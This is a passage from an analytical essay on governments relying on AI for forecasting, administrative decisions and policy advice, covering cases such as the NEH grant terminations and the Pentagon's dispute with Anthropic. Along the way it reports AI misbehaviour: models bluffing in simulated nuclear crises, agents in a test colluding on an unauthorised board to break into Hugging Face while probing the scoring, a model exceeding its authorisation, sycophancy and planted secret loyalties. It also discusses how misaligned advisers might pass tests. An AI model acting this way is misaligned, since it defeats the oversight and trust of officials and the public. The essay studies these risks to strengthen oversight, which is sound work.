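### Badly chosen questions

Forecasting questions need clear answers, so they can miss what officials need to know. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* reports that the IARPA tournaments favoured questions that were easy to write and settle, at the expense of policy relevance. For example, a labour ministry worried about AI might ask whether unemployment will exceed 6 per cent by December. A forecaster could confidently and correctly answer no while firms stop hiring graduates.

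AI forecasts cost little, so a ministry can ask fifty questions about graduates, wages and vacancies instead of one. Mantic's co-founder told The Straits Times that the most advanced systems also write their own questions. This brings forecasting closer to horizon scanning, though someone still has to decide which of several thousand questions are worth a minister's time. If several ministries use the same AI model, agreement between their forecasts is not independent confirmation.

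Officials who use ready-made forecasts may miss the benefits of working them out themselves, as they may with ready-made scenarios. Harford values the process of forecasting as well as the final number, and cites research by Tetlock, Mellers and Hal Arkes in which taking part in forecasting tournaments tended to reduce political polarisation.

### Forecasts that change what happens

A useful warning may prevent the event it predicts. If a forecaster gives an outbreak a 60 per cent chance and the ministry prevents it by vaccinating everybody at risk, the forecast gets a Brier score of 0.36, which is worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50 per cent. A government that judged its forecasters this way would end up trusting those whose warnings it had ignored. Forecasters can avoid the problem by stating the probability of an outbreak if the government does nothing, but then nobody can score the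 forecast once the government acts.

Some forecasts cause harm because people believe them. Scognamillo warns that a prediction of unrest, even an unjustified one, may tempt a regime to crack down in advance. Publishing where vulnerable people are expected to be can also expose them to unwelcome attention. In April 2026 the UN's migration agency predicted that drought, floods and fighting would drive 304,362 people in Somalia from their homes within three months. It published the forecast with less geographical detail than it had. This protects those people but makes it harder for aid groups outside the agency to know where to send food.

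## AI agents in place of officials

VA's software for survivors' claims already replaces officials in a small way, but it only follows fixed rules. An AI agent can also handle cases that have no exact written rules, by reading the documents, looking up records and choosing its next step. With a "human in the loop", an official approves each result before it takes effect. If the agency lets the agent decide and act, officials check only a sample of finished cases, or the exceptions that the agent refers to them.

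Delegation removes the main drawback of AI assistance, which is the time people spend checking its work. It also makes it hardest to defend the fourth premise, that governments can rely on AI without losing control of their decisions.

### Announcements and working systems

*The Agentic State* (2025), by Luukas Ilves (a former chief information officer of the Estonian government) and others, argues for rebuilding public administration around agents. Officials would set goals and limits, and agents would handle much of the remaining work, from permits to procurement. The paper describes a design for such a government and reports no results from one.

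The best-known example is in Albania. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister who would take over public procurement and end corruption in it. At the time, Diella was an assistant on the government's website that had helped people obtain documents since January. A presidential decree made Rama responsible for the "virtual minister".

Abu Dhabi, the largest of the United Arab Emirates, announced in January 2025 that it would automate all its government processes by 2027. Later that year its public services app gained a feature that handles routine tasks such as licence renewals and bills. These tasks need little judgement, and a resident can usually spot a mistake at once. They are a sensible place to start, but success with them is little evidence that an agent could decide a disputed claim.

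In February 2025, Futian, a district of Shenzhen in China, introduced 70 "digital employees" built on a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They correct the format of official documents, route residents' complaints to the right office and do similar clerical work. The district said they had cut the time for checking documents by 90 per cent. Its rules give each one a human guardian, who is responsible for what it does.

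In the US, the Internal Revenue Service uses AI agents from the software company Salesforce to process requests in three offices, including the one for appeals. A Salesforce executive said the agents would not pay out money or make final decisions, according to ExecutiveGov (2026), a trade site. In July 2026 the Department of Veterans Affairs gave Salesforce a contract worth up to $1.6 billion, partly for agents that will route cases and verify benefits. In a survey of federal technology executives, 15 per cent said their agencies had implemented agents and 53 per cent said they were exploring or testing them. ServiceNow, which sells such software, paid for the survey, and the 15 per cent could include agents that only look up records as well as agents that make decisions.

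Apart from handling routine transactions, these systems still only find information, advise or draft. The planned agents that would exercise judgement on their own are much further from operation than the titles "minister" and "employee" imply.

### When nobody is free to check

Staff cuts may push agencies to delegate work to AI agents sooner than ambitious plans do. In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, said that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because the government no longer had the resources, and that agents would have to do the work and then report back. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) also reports that he wants agents to have "minimal privileges, minimal role", and would let them run alone only in an agency that manages risk well, has analysed its networks, has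 a "demilitarized zone" and monitors its tools continuously.

Minimal privileges limit the harm an agent can do outside its task. If an agent that answers questions about farm loans can't open the payment system, neither a mistake nor a hacker can make it send money. But an agent that decides loan applications needs permission to refuse them, and with that permission alone it could wrongly refuse thousands of farmers.

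The network conditions have the same limit. A demilitarized zone is a separate part of a network between an organisation's internal systems and the internet, which makes it harder for an intruder to move between them. Analysing the network shows which systems an agent could reach. Both help to keep an agent out of systems it shouldn't reach, but neither prevents it from making a wrongful refusal through the systems it is allowed to use. A risk management framework could cover bad decisions too, if somebody lists them as a risk and has time to look for them.

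Of Rojas's conditions, continuous monitoring most directly replaces the human in the loop. Software can do it easily when the warning signs are technical, such as an agent contacting an unknown server, but judging whether a loan decision was fair takes a person, or another AI system that somebody has to check. The conditions therefore suit Rojas's own field, IT security, much better than decisions about people.

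At the same event Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, defended keeping a human in the loop. He compared using AI to giving a child a gun, and said "you are still responsible for the consequences". The cybersecurity agencies of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand were also cautious in joint guidance on AI agents in 2026. They advise organisations to begin with low-risk tasks, restrict agents' access, expect unexpected behaviour and prefer actions that can be reversed, even when they are less efficient. Rojas's minimal privileges fit that advice, but giving up human review because there are too few staff does not.

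### What a sample can find

Suppose an office runs 2,000 agents that each decide 50 applications a day, and its 50 staff can each check 20 decisions a day. The staff would check 1,000 of the 100,000 daily decisions, or 1 per cent. Suppose also that the agents normally get 2 per cent of cases wrong. The table shows what the staff would find on an average day and on days with one of two different faults.

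| Situation | Wrong decisions that day | Errors in the 1,000 cases checked |
|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 2,000 | 20 |
| A software update raises the error rate to 5 per cent | 5,000 | 50 |
| The agents also wrongly refuse all 100 applicants from one small group | About 2,100 | 21 |

The normal figure varies by chance between about 11 and 29 on most days, so staff would notice the bad update almost at once. They would hardly ever notice the third fault, although it is the worst for the people affected. Even on a normal day, staff would correct only 20 of the 2,000 mistakes. Sampling measures how well the agents are doing, but people who receive wrong decisions still need another way to get them corrected.

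The staff could find the third fault by sampling each group of applicants separately, if they knew which groups to separate. Two thousand agents running on the same model are also less varied than 2,000 officials. When one official misreads a rule, colleagues may read it correctly, but all copies of a model are likely to make the same mistake on the same day.

### The humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a US agency that funds research, books and museums, ended more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million in early April 2025. The grantees sued, and in May 2026 a federal judge in New York, Colleen McMahon, found the terminations unlawful. She based her account, in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026), on emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

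NEH staff had rated recent grants by how closely they related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and similar subjects that President Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of DOGE, the cost-cutting team, then took over. Fox gave ChatGPT the short descriptions of grants staff had marked "N/A", or not applicable. He asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?", and told it to answer yes or no with a reason, in under 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and nobody at DOGE read the grant applications.

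ChatGPT classified a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes as related to DEI. It also flagged a whaling museum's new pavilion because the museum wanted to create an "inclusive" experience. Fox combined such classifications with the staff's ratings to produce the lists of grants to cancel. Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chairman, did not know that AI had been used. When he asked DOGE to spare grants whose stated reasons showed no link to DEI, Fox and Cavanaugh refused. DOGE then sent the termination letters under his name.

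DOGE's lists of grants drew on staff ratings and Fox's keyword searches as well as ChatGPT's outputs, so *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) goes too far in saying that DOGE adopted those outputs as the basis for ending all 1,400 grants. DOGE put about 1,477 grants on its lists and spared only about 40, less than 3 per cent. Because it spared so few, ChatGPT probably did less to select grants than to supply reasons for cancelling ones that the staff had cleared.

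The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination. McMahon answered, "There is no distinction to be drawn here between the Government and ChatGPT." DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. The government could not name one case in which Fox had disagreed with ChatGPT's reason and kept the grant. McMahon compared the government's excuse to that of lawyers who blame AI for invented citations in their briefs.

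The same reasoning should apply to an agent that chose its own method. In this case people wrote the question, which made it easy to trace the policy back to them. An agency that told an agent only to "find wasteful grants" could claim that it never intended the result, but it would still have selected the agent, given it the power to act and let the decisions stand. The ruling came from a single trial judge, though, and does not bind other courts.

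The ruling is narrower as a judgment on AI. McMahon found that the terminations violated free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. The policy would have been unlawful even if the model had classified every grant perfectly. Ascher concludes only that language models are tools and that agencies should not treat them as decision-makers.

The grants were also terminated much faster than the court ruled on the terminations. DOGE first met NEH's leaders on 12 March 2025, and the termination letters went out about three weeks later. A senior NEH official could recall only "a couple" of terminations in the previous two decades. The court set the terminations aside 13 months after the letters went out. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, an entry dated 30 June 2026,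 NEH had begun to restore the grants. The entry mentions no appeal by the government, which still had time to file one. The plaintiffs had appealed in August 2025, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, but that appeal concerned an earlier order dismissing some of their claims.

### A file for every system

The government's first account of the NEH decision consisted of 27 documents, none of which mentioned generative AI. It handed over about 3,700 more after McMahon ordered it to complete the record. Caputo, whose work on the capability-accountability trap is discussed above, proposes that agencies document their use of AI from the start in a "Model and System Dossier". For each AI system an agency relies on to make a rule or decide someone's case, the dossier would state what the system does, what data it uses, how well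 it performs for different groups, how the agency tested and monitors it, and which official is responsible. Mail-sorting software would need much less documentation than a system that recommends refusing disability benefits.

A dossier would have exposed several faults in the NEH review. Fox would have had to state whether a person read each answer. He would also have needed a performance test, which he could have built from NEH staff's earlier judgments of the same grants. There were no known overrides at NEH, and Caputo suggests monitoring how often officials override a system, since an official who never does so is probably not reviewing anything.

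However, a dossier can't make an agency honest. The Clearinghouse reports that the plaintiffs accused McDonald and the two DOGE staff of failing to preserve Signal messages, and that McDonald testified he had set his messages to delete automatically after "a matter of days". Officials could also write a misleading dossier to hide their reasons. Even then, the dossier would give a court something definite to compare with the facts, as long as outsiders could still obtain those facts.

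Caputo's second proposal would require an agency to update the dossier, give notice and explain the expected effects whenever a model change is "material", meaning that it significantly alters outcomes, reasoning or who is affected. An agency normally has to consult the public before changing a regulation, but a new version of a model can change decisions just as much while the text stays the same.

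Suppose an agency tests a new model on 1,000 old disability claims, and it approves 384 where the old model approved 380. The new model may have approved 32 claims that the old one refused, and refused 28 that the old one approved. Sixty people would get a different answer, perhaps because the new model gives more weight to medical evidence and less to work history. A test of the approval rate alone would miss this, which is why Caputo also looks at reasoning.

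Caputo also has to answer a legal objection. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that judges can't require public consultation when an agency changes its interpretation of a rule, unless the statute requires it. Caputo replies that a material model change effectively amends the rule, so the existing procedure for amendments should apply. An agency could answer that the rule is the same and the software applies it better. Notice also takes time, and a government that adopted each new model as it appeared might have to give notice several times a year.

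His third proposal, "deference to audit", would give agencies a reason to accept this burden. If an agency kept the dossier, tested and monitored its system, and had independent auditors verify the results, judges would presume the technical side of its decisions was reasonable. Challengers could still win by finding a specific flaw, such as a bias the tests missed.

Good auditors are essential to this plan. Caputo would divide the auditing among units inside agencies, GAO, the inspectors general and, for the most important systems, a central office, and accepts that the outside bodies would need more technical staff. VA's weaker checks on its automated decisions are a warning. Deference must also be limited to technical questions. An audit might have shown that ChatGPT could identify DEI-related grants very accurately, but it could not have made a link to DEI a lawful reason to cancel them.

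### Decisions that Europe reserves for people

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A member state can pass a law that allows such decisions, provided that the law protects the people affected.

Because the GDPR restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, an agency might try to avoid the rule by adding a token human signature. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed part of this gap in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it to accept or refuse a customer. By the same logic, ChatGPT's yes or no could count as the decision if an official simply adopted it. But the GDPR protects individuals, and most of the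 NEH letters went to organisations.

Germany's administrative procedure law lets a machine issue a decision on its own only if a legal provision permits this and the decision leaves no room for discretion or judgement. A tax assessment can qualify, but a ruling on whether a job is "suitable" for an unemployed person can't. The rule is clear, and officials can apply it without auditing anything. It would also keep people in charge of the slowest and most difficult cases, so agents could speed those up only by helping to prepare them. Caputo's rules would let agencies automate more of these cases, but would require trust in the auditors.

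### The right to appeal

Appeals can correct individual errors that a sample misses, as long as people know what to appeal against. The NEH letters said the grants no longer served the agency's priorities and did not mention ChatGPT. They also told recipients that "exceptional circumstances" ruled out the usual notification process. Katalin Balog, a philosopher, was required to take leave from her teaching job to accept a $60,000 fellowship, and then lost the rest of it.

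Appeals reveal only some of an agency's mistakes. People rarely complain about money they should not have received, and many who are wrongly refused give up. If agents refuse 30,000 people a day and one in ten appeals, the agency gets 3,000 appeals a day. If each official decides six a day, the agency needs 500 officials for appeals, far more than the 50 who check the agents' work in the earlier example. Without them, faster first decisions would only move the queue to the appeal stage, as seems to be happening at the Social Security Administration.

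Agencies could reduce the number of appeals by letting agents approve applications on their own and sending every proposed refusal to an official, much as VA does with survivors' claims. If 70 per cent of applications succeed, officials read only the other 30 per cent. The government would lose some money to wrong approvals, but these are often easier to correct than wrong refusals. This works less well where the state takes something away, as in tax penalties or cancelled grants, because an official would then have to review nearly all of the agent's proposals.

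Governments might eventually let agents hear appeals as well. Kolt notes that AI systems can already write opinions that resemble a judge's, and that much legal theory bases the legitimacy of legal institutions on their human origins. If a second copy of the same model heard the appeal, it would tend to repeat the first one's mistakes. A different model might catch many of them, but if it also refused the applicant, no one who could be held responsible for the decision would have heard the case.

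## Relying on advice from AI that may be wrong or misaligned

Officials who sign every decision can still lose control of those decisions if the AI's advice is bad and nobody notices. The fourth premise, that governments can rely on AI without losing control, therefore has to hold for AI that only gives advice as well as for agents that make decisions.

Suppose a trade minister asks an AI adviser whether to ban exports of a chemical with both industrial and military uses. The adviser recommends against a ban, and this turns out to be bad advice. The adviser could have gone wrong in three ways.

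- The adviser may have made an honest error, such as counting six countries that produce the chemical when there are only two. With six producers, a ban would have achieved little.
- It may have been sycophantic, which means that it told the minister what she seemed to want to hear. Her question may have shown that she disliked the idea of a ban.
- It may be misaligned and pursue an aim that nobody intended. For example, it might favour whatever keeps chip factories supplied, and those factories buy the chemical.

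Bad advice could look the same whether it came from an honest error, sycophancy or misalignment, but officials would need different tests to find the cause. They can catch an honest error by checking the advice against trade records. To detect sycophancy, two officials can ask the same question, one sounding keen on a ban and the other opposed, and see whether the answer changes. A misaligned adviser could pass both tests, because its facts might all be correct and its answer the same whoever asks. Officials would be more likely to detect misalignment from a pattern across many recommendations, for instance if they nearly always suit the same industry.

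### Honest errors and unstable answers

Researchers have often tested AI advice on foreign policy, where a mistake could do great harm. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera and colleagues, 2024) describes an early war game in which most models escalated conflicts between invented countries and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. The paper suggests that the models may have learned this from scholarship on international relations, which covers how conflicts escalate more than how they calm down. That explanation was untested, but if it is right, the error came from the models' training data and was not deliberate.

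The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the data company Scale AI have since built two sets of test questions. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) gave seven models from 2024 a choice of actions in 400 scenarios. The models differed widely in how readily they recommended force. The smaller of two Llama models from Meta recommended it much more often than the larger one, so a department that switched to a cheaper version of the same product could have received more warlike advice.

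In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight newer models each question about nuclear policy five times, with the options in random order. In the crisis scenarios, a model could recommend restraint, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of these questions. On 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. A government that asked only once would have received advice that depended partly on chance.

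Officials can easily discover this kind of instability by asking a question several times, but a stable answer may still be bad. Google's Gemini was the most consistent model in the crisis scenarios, but it also recommended using nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers.

The benchmark has no correct answers or human answers for comparison, so it can't show how often the models were wrong. The fixed options also distort the results. When the researchers repeated some arms control questions with "None of the above" as an option, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and each time they proposed cooperating under certain conditions.

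Differences between countries are hard to interpret too. The 2025 benchmark found that models recommended more force to the US and Britain than to Russia and China. In the nuclear benchmark, models recommended nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the US. Some of these differences may be reasonable because countries have different nuclear policies. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. Jensen and colleagues therefore decline to call the differences bias.

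### Advice that follows the question

Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because it had made the model excessively flattering. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users.

It can be hard to tell sycophancy from a sensible response to new information. In some versions of the nuclear scenarios, the researchers added one sentence saying the country's survival was at stake and another raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. Three of the eight models then recommended nuclear options significantly more often, by 4 to 8 percentage points. A threat to the country's survival is a new fact that might justify different advice, but the mention of a strike mostly reveals what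 the questioner has in mind. The researchers always added the two sentences together, so nobody can tell which one changed the answers. A good test for sycophancy would change only the official's apparent wishes.

Officials can reduce the risk of advice skewed toward their own views by asking for it before they state a preference. This works less well for a minister whose views are well known, since a model may have learned them from her speeches.

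### Do current models have aims of their own?

Current models can deceive when a game rewards it. Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises (*AI Arms and Influence*, 2026). On each turn, a model announced what it intended to do and then privately chose an action, which could be different. At low stakes, 84 per cent of Claude's actions matched its announcements. Once a crisis reached the nuclear level, most of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced.

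The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when they were losing. GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four that it played against other models. In games with a deadline, it escalated much further and won six out of eight. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

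The models were deceiving an opponent in a game that allowed bluffing, which is weak evidence that they would deceive a government they were advising. An incident involving AI agents is better evidence of unintended aims. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked.

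In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. The tests caught this before the public release, which is encouraging. Both cases make it less safe to assume that a capable model has only the aims its developers intended, though neither involved slanted advice to officials. People could also deliberately build a hidden loyalty into a model.

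### Would officials notice?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject it even when it is reliable. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's computer had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification. In 2003, faults in the automated systems of Patriot missiles and the military's habit of relying on the automatic settings contributed to two accidents that killed three people.

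Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied this problem with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. After AI advice, people who knew least about AI switched about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with some background and 16 per cent for those with the most. A little knowledge of AI may therefore make people more easily swayed than none, although switching is a mistake only when the advice is wrong.

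Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the US Army academy at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the earlier sample who were of similar age and education. When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for the comparison group. The cadets switched more often when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, while the comparison group hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers. Training may explain the difference, but the groups took part three years apart and the cadets were better at the task to begin with.

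Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. The advice was correct in only about half of the trials, so this figure implies that people rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. I can't take that as a measure of distrust, because many people had probably already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

The experiment also differs from a minister's situation because the researchers measured automation bias only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice by looking. They left out the harder rounds because they had hidden part of the aircraft, so nobody could check the advice that way. Ministers who ask about a new problem usually can't check the advice either.

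### Advice that persuades too well

A bad adviser does more damage if it is also persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In one, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

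The AI's advantage came largely from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had spent eight more hours practising against it. The unrestricted AI made about 37 factual claims in a conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across the experiments, conversations with more claims tended to be more persuasive. Listeners could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

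The participants were members of the public in paid online surveys, and the researchers had told the AI to persuade them. Officials would know more about their subject, and a good adviser would not be trying to win an argument. Among participants the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading would help little when a minister makes a decision the same afternoon. A department could reduce the risk by limiting advice to a few claims and having someone check each one before the minister reads it.

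### Why good test results may not be enough

The main argument against relying on AI advisers can be set out in four steps.

1. Officials want AI advice most when they can't check it, because a problem is new, urgent or too complicated for their staff.
2. Misaligned advice does the most harm on those questions, since nobody is likely to catch it.
3. Governments can test an adviser only on questions whose answers somebody can find out.
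4. An adviser could do well on those questions and still give bad advice on the others.

Good test results can give governments limited assurance where they most need it, because an AI adviser may treat new cases differently from test cases. Suppose a ministry tests an adviser on 1,000 past cases and finds no harmful recommendations. The ministry can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 3 in 1,000 of the adviser's recommendations on new cases are harmful, provided the adviser treats those cases the same way. Otherwise, the test provides very little evidence about them.

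The fourth step is the most disputed. The same model answers both kinds of question, so many of its honest errors probably appear in both, which makes testing worthwhile. But its behaviour can change with the situation even if it has no hidden aim. A government that had seen GPT-5.2 only in Payne's games without deadlines would have wrongly expected restraint in a crisis. In the nuclear benchmark, Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, yet it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than most of the others. A misaligned model might also learn to recognise tests, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were apparently trying to understand how a test worked.

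Officials can often check the reasons for a recommendation even when they can't check the recommendation itself. If an AI's advice to a trade minister depends on how many countries make a chemical, for example, the minister's staff can look that up. This works well when the advice depends on a few facts, but a misaligned adviser could use only true facts and leave out those that count against its recommendation. Officials can also wait and compare the advice with the outcome. That helps with forecasts that can be checked within months, but it comes too late for a single decision about war.

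The most serious objection to this concern is that ministers already depend on human experts whose work they can't check, and who also make mistakes, flatter and have agendas. Governments manage this partly because experts have reputations to lose and disagree with one another. An AI adviser has no career to protect, and whether AI advisers disagree in a useful way depends on how many different systems a government uses.

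### When every agency has the same adviser

Suppose five agencies face the same question, and each one's adviser is wrong 5 per cent of the time. If the advisers err independently, the chance that all five are wrong is 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million. If all five agencies use the same model and it makes the same mistake everywhere, the chance is 5 per cent.

| What goes wrong | Independent advisers | One shared model |
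|---|---|---|
| At least one agency gets bad advice | 22.6% | 5% |
| Most of the agencies get bad advice | 0.12% | 5% |
| All five get bad advice | 0.00003% | 5% |

The average number of agencies with bad advice is the same in both columns, and a shared model makes it less likely that any agency gets bad advice. But when a shared model makes a mistake, every agency gets the same bad advice and none is left to object, while a mistake by an independent adviser usually leaves four agencies that can.

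Five different models may not make independent mistakes, since developers train them on much of the same text. Suppose each model is wrong 5 per cent of the time, and that in 1 per cent of cases a common source misleads all five, while their other mistakes are independent. The chance that all five are wrong is then about 1 per cent, more than 30,000 times higher than if all their mistakes were independent. In the nuclear benchmark, eight models from American and Chinese companies recommended against building nuclear weapons in at least 99 per cent of their answers. That may be excellent advice, but the models' agreement is weaker evidence for it than eight independent judgments would be.

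### Slower forms of dependence

Even accurate AI advice can weaken a government over time if its staff stop practising the work. Medicine provides some evidence of this. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported on doctors at four Polish clinics who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found growths in about 28 per cent of patients before AI was introduced and about 22 per cent afterwards. The study compared two periods, so other changes may explain part of the drop. A ministry would find a similar loss harder to notice, because nobody counts the objections that an analyst failed to raise.

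*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose control of society without any AI system seizing power. Governments serve citizens partly because they need citizens to work, pay taxes and staff the state. As AI replaces people in these roles, governments would have less reason to respond to them, and voting might not be enough to make up for it. The paper cites a warning by Critch and Russell about competition that pushes institutions to "operate more quickly through internal automation." The case for giving governments AI is uncomfortably similar, because it also rests on the need to act faster.

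*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose power. Advanced AI needs chip factories, power stations and a great deal of investment, and a society with failing institutions might not keep supplying them. Gradual change also gives people time to notice and object.

These are good reasons to doubt the most extreme outcome, but a single department could become dependent on AI long before society reached that point. Each step might look sensible on its own. For example, the department might not replace a retiring analyst because the software does the job well. If it later wanted to stop using the software, it might have nobody who could take over the work.

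### What a careful government could do

Officials can ask different models for second opinions, but they should first check that the models differ on the subject in question. In the nuclear benchmark, two Chinese models, DeepSeek and GLM, gave more similar advice on crises than any other pair, but quite different advice on arms control. It also helps to ask people whom a mistake would harm, since they have reason to look for one.

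Governments can also test models on past decisions. Their archives contain many unpublished cases, so the outcomes are unlikely to be in a model's training data. Staff could change the names and dates in some of these cases and mix them with current questions, which would make it harder for a model to detect the test. They could then check whether its mistakes were random or tended to favour someone.

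Keeping staff who can do the work without AI is the safeguard that helps with all three failures. A department could require analysts to write down their own answer before they see the AI's, as the people in the aircraft experiments did. This would keep them in practice, and after a year the department could see which answers had been right where the two differed. It would also use up some of the time that AI was supposed to save.

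## Relying on the companies and officials who control the AI

An engineer at the company that built the trade minister's AI adviser might own shares in a chip maker and have trained the adviser to protect them, which could explain why it favoured chip factories over an export ban. This would be a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition built into an AI system so that it serves a particular person or group. A misaligned adviser, by contrast, has an aim that nobody chose. The minister would get the same advice in either case, but better training methods can't stop someone from planting a loyalty on purpose.

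Vendor capture is a government's loss of independence from the company that supplies its AI. It can happen even when the AI's advice is honest and accurate. Suppose a ministry's own analysts have retired and its files work only with one company's software. If that company asks for an exemption from a new law, the minister may grant it because she can't run the ministry without the software.

Some cases fit neither definition. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Anthropic's model Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The refusals came from safeguards that Anthropic had chosen for the general public. Anthropic had been open about having safeguards, and it worked with the government to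 remove the obstacle.

### How a supplier gains a hold

The supplier's contract may forbid some uses of the AI. Less obviously, the supplier can raise its price because switching is expensive. Suppose a department pays 10 million a year for an AI service, and a rival offers an equally good one for the same price. Switching would cost 12 million for new connections, tests and staff training. Spread over three years, that is 4 million a year, so the current supplier can charge almost 14 million a year before switching would save the department money. A low initial price, such as the one-dollar offers that some AI companies made to US agencies in 2025, is therefore a poor guide to later prices.

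Updates are harder to judge. Developers can't patch a model such as Claude like ordinary software, so they train a new model to replace it. On the Pentagon's systems, cloud providers and the department test each new Claude by giving it realistic prompts and examining the answers. They can reject a model that does badly, but they can't see why its behaviour has changed. Departments that use an ordinary commercial service may not be able to reject a new model, because the supplier decides when to retire the old one.

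An AI supplier that can read officials' questions learns what a department is planning before the public does. A government with enough bargaining power can prevent this. Anthropic, for example, could not see the Pentagon's prompts.

AI companies are also among the firms that governments most need to regulate. An agency drafting a rule on AI safety might use one company's model to summarise the comments on it, including that company's. Even if the summary is fair, the agency may hesitate to fine a firm whose software its staff rely on. A partial precedent is the US law that, since 2002, has barred audit firms from selling many consulting services to companies whose books they audit. An AI regulator could at least avoid using a company's model in any work that concerns that company.

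### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

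In the autumn of 2025 the Defense Department asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that no supplier should have a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the official who led the talks, later testified that Anthropic had expected the department to call it in real time if it needed an exception.

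Court records and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* give the sequence that followed.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". |
| 27 February | President Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth allows the military up to six months to switch, and forbids its contractors to do any business with the company. |
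| 3 March | Hegseth designates Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two separate laws. |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in California and in Washington, DC. |
| 26 March | Judge Rita Lin in California suspends the measures before her. |
| 8 April | The appeals court in Washington refuses to suspend the designation under the other law. |
| 27 August | Lin rules most of the measures in her case unlawful. |
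| 25 September | The appeals court upholds the designation under the other law by two votes to one. |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case. |

Hegseth had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national security. He was therefore prepared to treat Anthropic either as a danger to the military or as essential to it.

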